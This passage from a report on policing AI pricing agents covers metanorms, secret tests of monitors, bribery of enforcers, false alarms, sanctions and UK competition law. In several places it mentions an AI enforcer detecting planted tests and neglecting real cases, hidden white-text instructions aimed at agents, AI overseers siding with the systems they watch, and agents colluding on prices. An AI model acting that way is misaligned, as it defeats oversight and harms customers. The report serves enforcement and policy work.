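Agents could also police one another, if something made them do it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his simulation, an agent that broke a rule gained 3 points, and every other agent lost 1. Any agent that saw the breach could take 9 points from the offender but lost 2 points itself by doing so. More successful agents had more successors in the next generation. Only the punisher lost points by punishing, while everyone shared the benefit, so agents tended to stop punishing, and breaking the rule then became profitable.

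Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents must punish those who fail to punish. An agent that ignored a breach saved 2 points but could now lose 9, so ignoring breaches lost points on average if the chance of punishment was above 2/9, or about 22%. With the metanorm, agents in all five runs came to follow the original rule and enforce it.

Someone must also punish agents that let idle observers go unpunished. Axelrod avoided this further level by giving each agent a single tendency to punish, which applied to both offenders and idle observers. Real agents could easily be more willing to punish one than the other. José Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and found that the rule could still collapse if they ran the simulation for longer or changed its settings slightly.

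A metanorm can also help a cartel. Sellers lose money when they retaliate against a price cut, so each would prefer to leave retaliation to the others. A cartel removes that temptation if it also punishes members that don't retaliate.

### Secret tests of the monitor

An authority cannot recognise an idle enforcer by counting the cartels it catches. As *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out, different levels of monitoring can produce the same number of detections. Suppose a diligent enforcer catches 90% of cartels. Few sellers take the risk, so only 10 cartels form and it catches 9. If an idle enforcer catches only 10%, more sellers take the risk and 90 cartels form, so it also catches 9.

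*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, final version 2012) offers a solution. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

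An authority could test an enforcement agent in the same way by planting cartels among its cases. Suppose an inspection costs the enforcer 1 euro and 5% of cases are planted. In Rahman's formula, the pay for a correct answer is inversely proportional to how often that answer is the right one. The authority might pay 1.16 euros for a correct "no cartel" and 22 euros for finding a planted cartel:

| What the enforcer does | Average pay per case (euros) | Left after costs |
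|---|---|---|
| Inspects and reports what it finds | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| Always reports "no cartel" | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always reports "cartel" | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The enforcer earns the most by inspecting. It also reports real cartels, although this scheme pays nothing for them, because it cannot tell them from planted ones. With these figures, inspecting remains the best choice as long as real cartels make up less than about 9% of the cases that were not planted. The authority must offer larger rewards if it plants cases less often. For example, if it planted one case in 1,000, it would have to pay about 1,100 euros for finding it.

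Employers and governments already run such tests. Rahman mentions airport security staff who see false images of bombs on their X-ray screens, and police officers who find wallets of marked money that their own department has dropped. Software enforcers can be easy to test, since the authority can slip a simulated market into their queue without any real seller overcharging a customer.

Rahman also showed why the chain of monitors need not be endless. If no test can detect an enforcer's departure from its instructions, its reports follow the same pattern as an obedient enforcer's, whatever the sellers do, so they still reveal breaches. Only departures that make the reports less informative matter, and a suitable test can detect those.

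The scheme breaks down if the monitor learns which cases are tests. Rahman acknowledges that a worker who has been secretly told to misbehave can simply tell the monitor, and both can then avoid their work. An AI enforcer might recognise tests without being told, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with Andon Labs' vending simulation. The enforcer could then inspect the cases that looked artificial and neglect the rest. Someone also has to choose the tests and pay the rewards honestly, so the scheme reduces the number of parties that people must trust to one, but not to zero.

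### The price of silence

An enforcer that finds a cartel can still take a bribe to keep quiet. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor who may find proof of something the workers want to hide. The supervisor can conceal the proof but cannot forge it. To get an honest report, the employer has to pay the supervisor at least as much as the workers would pay for silence.

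In the earlier leniency example, each cartel member expected a further gain of 100 euros and faced a fine of 400 if caught. It would therefore pay up to 500 euros to keep an enforcer quiet, and the total grows with the cartel:

| Members | Most they would pay for silence (euros) | Fines after a report (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |

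The fines never quite cover the reward. Raising them does not help, because each extra euro of fine also makes the enforcer's silence worth a euro more to the cartel. But bribes, unlike fines, have to be hidden. If hiding a bribe used up half of it, the enforcer would receive at most 250 euros per member, and the authority could outbid the cartel and have money left over. Tracing payments between sellers and enforcers may therefore be a cheaper protection than large rewards.

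A large cartel also has trouble collecting the bribe, since each member would rather let the others pay. More importantly, it has more members who might inform. Suppose a cartel of 100 will earn 10,000 euros, and the authority offers immunity and 150 euros to the first member that reports. The other members could easily outbid that offer for one wavering member, but keeping all 100 quiet would take 15,000 euros. Bribing an outside enforcer is easier because it means paying only one person or program, unless the cartel's members are copies that always choose alike.

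Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses both methods. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) says the CMA pays up to £250,000 to anyone who reports an illegal cartel, including one run by algorithms. The CMA has also extended leniency to companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These offers are for people and companies, so an agent can help only if its owner lets it send reports or if someone reads its records.

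The supervisor in Tirole's model wants money, but money would motivate a program only if its owner had given it a goal that money serves. A cartel would probably bribe the owner instead, or manipulate the program for almost nothing. Prompers and colleagues warn that companies can hide instructions to AI agents in ordinary material, such as in tiny white text on a white background. Sellers could put such text in the records that an enforcement agent reads, and rewarding the agent for honest reporting would not protect against it. AI overseers have sided with the systems they were supposed to watch in some tests, even without a bribe.

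### Ten false alarms for every cartel

In a large population, most of an enforcer's accusations may be wrong even if it is honest and diligent. Suppose there are a million groups of sellers, of which 1,000 are cartels, and a detector flags 95% of the cartels and 1% of the innocent groups. It finds 950 cartels but also flags 9,990 innocent groups, so about 91% of its accusations are false. It takes only 1,415 sellers to form about a million pairs.

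For half of the accusations to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 innocent groups. The authority could instead run a second, equally accurate test on every flagged group. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 900 cartels and 100 innocent groups would remain. If both tests used the same model and made the same errors on the same evidence, the second might remove almost no false alarms. A quick check of prices followed by a forced price cut in a copy of the market would work better, because the two tests rely on different evidence.

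Repeated checks make honest sellers more likely to be falsely accused. With weekly checks and independent errors, an innocent group has about a 41% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. If accusations led directly to fines, sellers might avoid anything that looked suspicious, such as matching a rival's price cut, and customers would be worse off.

Owners can copy enforcement agents as easily as pricing agents to handle more checks, but it is harder to add people to judge the accusations. An office that could investigate 100 groups a year would need about 109 years to get through the 10,940 that the detector flagged. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of multi-agent systems can become overloaded faster than people can step in. In consumer protection, the CMA already uses AI agents to look for breaches, and it recently opened investigations into 8 businesses and sent advisory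 letters to 100 others. It treats the output of its AI tools as one part of the evidence and still does its usual legal and economic analysis.

An authority could let programs immediately take measures that are easy to undo if mistaken, such as delaying the price data that a suspected group receives, and leave decisions about fines to people. This would help enforcers keep up with fast agents, but it would also give a corrupt or faulty enforcer more power.

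### On whom does the sanction land?

A sanction has to penalise whoever can change the agent's behaviour. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents with employees and other people who act for someone else. Law and economics offer familiar ways to control such people, mainly incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, because they make many decisions very quickly and nobody can interpret those decisions.

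A fine deters a person who would rather keep the money. An AI agent owns nothing, so a fine affects it only through what it has learned or what it reads. A Q-learner records the fine as a lower profit and may change its prices. Garra's and Cahyono's experiments suggest that an LLM agent may not connect the loss with what it did.

Deleting or banning the agent may be no more effective. If collusion earns an owner an extra 60 euros a day and a new copy costs 5 euros to start, the owner can replace the agent every day and still gain 55 euros a day. Reid and colleagues add that agents may replicate themselves, so it can be unclear which copy to hold responsible for an earlier one's actions.

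For these reasons, many proposals tie each agent to a person or company. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends giving each agent a lasting, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a legally responsible owner. A penalty then stays with the owner when one copy of the agent replaces another. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), another CMA paper, describes reliable ways to verify an agent's identity and authority to act as essential once agents make contracts for their users. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing.

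Identifying an agent's owner is not enough if the owner is a company with almost no assets. A fine of 50,000 euros means little to a company that has 200 euros, and its founders can start another. A marketplace could require a deposit or insurance that grows with an owner's sales, though this would keep out some small sellers. Lasting identities would also help cartels, because members could tell which rival had cut its price and punish only that one.

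The owner may also be the wrong target for a fine. Suppose 1,000 shops rent pricing agents that run on the same model. Each shop profits from high prices, but only the model's developer can retrain it. Fining the shops might push them to demand a better model. Fining the developer would work faster, but the developer may not know what its customers use the model for. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that companies now have to settle in their contracts who pays when an agent acts on its own judgement and causes harm that nobody predicted.

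### Laws about agreements between companies

Competition law already applies to companies that use AI agents, but much of it depends on contact or understanding between them. In Britain, the main ban on cartels, known as the Chapter I prohibition, covers agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses. A concerted practice is cooperation that stops short of an agreement but knowingly replaces competition. The CMA's 2026 text goes through four situations, which it takes from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

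| Situation | Position in Britain |
|---|---|
| Companies agree to collude and use software to carry it out | Clearly illegal |
| Competitors exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data provider | Can be illegal, even without direct contact |
| Each company uses software that reacts predictably and punishes price cuts | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
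| AI systems learn to coordinate although nobody intended it | The CMA describes the risk but does not say when the ban would apply |

In 2016 the CMA dealt with a case in which two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that in March 2026 the CMA began to examine whether the hotel groups Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar. The CMA has not found that any of these companies broke the law.

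*Agentic AI and consumers* states that businesses remain responsible for pricing decisions that AI systems shape. Prompers and colleagues quote European Commission guidelines that compare an algorithm to an employee working under the company's direction, so the company is liable for what the algorithm does. By that reasoning, a company whose agent proposed a minimum price to a rival's agent, as the vending agents did, would find it hard to argue that it had agreed to nothing. In Britain, fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime.

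Companies are harder to prosecute when their agents reach high prices without an agreement. Prompers and colleagues point out that parallel behaviour by competitors is not unlawful in itself. They expect authorities to examine whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented its agent's collusion. This would give companies a reason to test their agents before using them. But a company that tests carefully and finds nothing might have a good defence even while its customers overpay.

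A company's instructions to its agent may be poor evidence of what the company intends. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two agents running on Google's Gemini choose how much of two products to make. Agents prompted to dominate the market and undercut the rival had partly divided the products between them after five rounds, while agents given a neutral prompt about efficiency divided the market completely after two. Each test lasted only ten rounds, so the difference in speed may be chance, but a regulator would find nothing incriminating in the neutral prompt. Jain and Kiran want companies to disclose their pricing prompts and to test several wordings before using one.

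The CMA similarly advises companies to test different prompts and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Testing is probably the more useful advice, since such instructions sometimes backfired in the experiments described earlier.

A developer that sells the same model to competing shops may also fall outside these rules. The CMA warns that providers of pricing services can be liable, but its examples involve confidential information passing between rivals, and copies of one model can arrive at the same high price using only public data.

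Britain's CMA can also open a market investigation, in which it examines why competition in a whole market is weak and can order changes without proving that the companies reached any understanding. It could require sellers to delay the publication of their prices to one another. This power suits cases where agents collude without communicating, or charge high prices without colluding at all. But a market investigation only changes how companies must behave in future and does not fine them for past prices, so a company loses nothing by waiting for one. It is also slow. The usual time limit is 18 months, in which an agent that reprices every hour sets about 13,000 prices.
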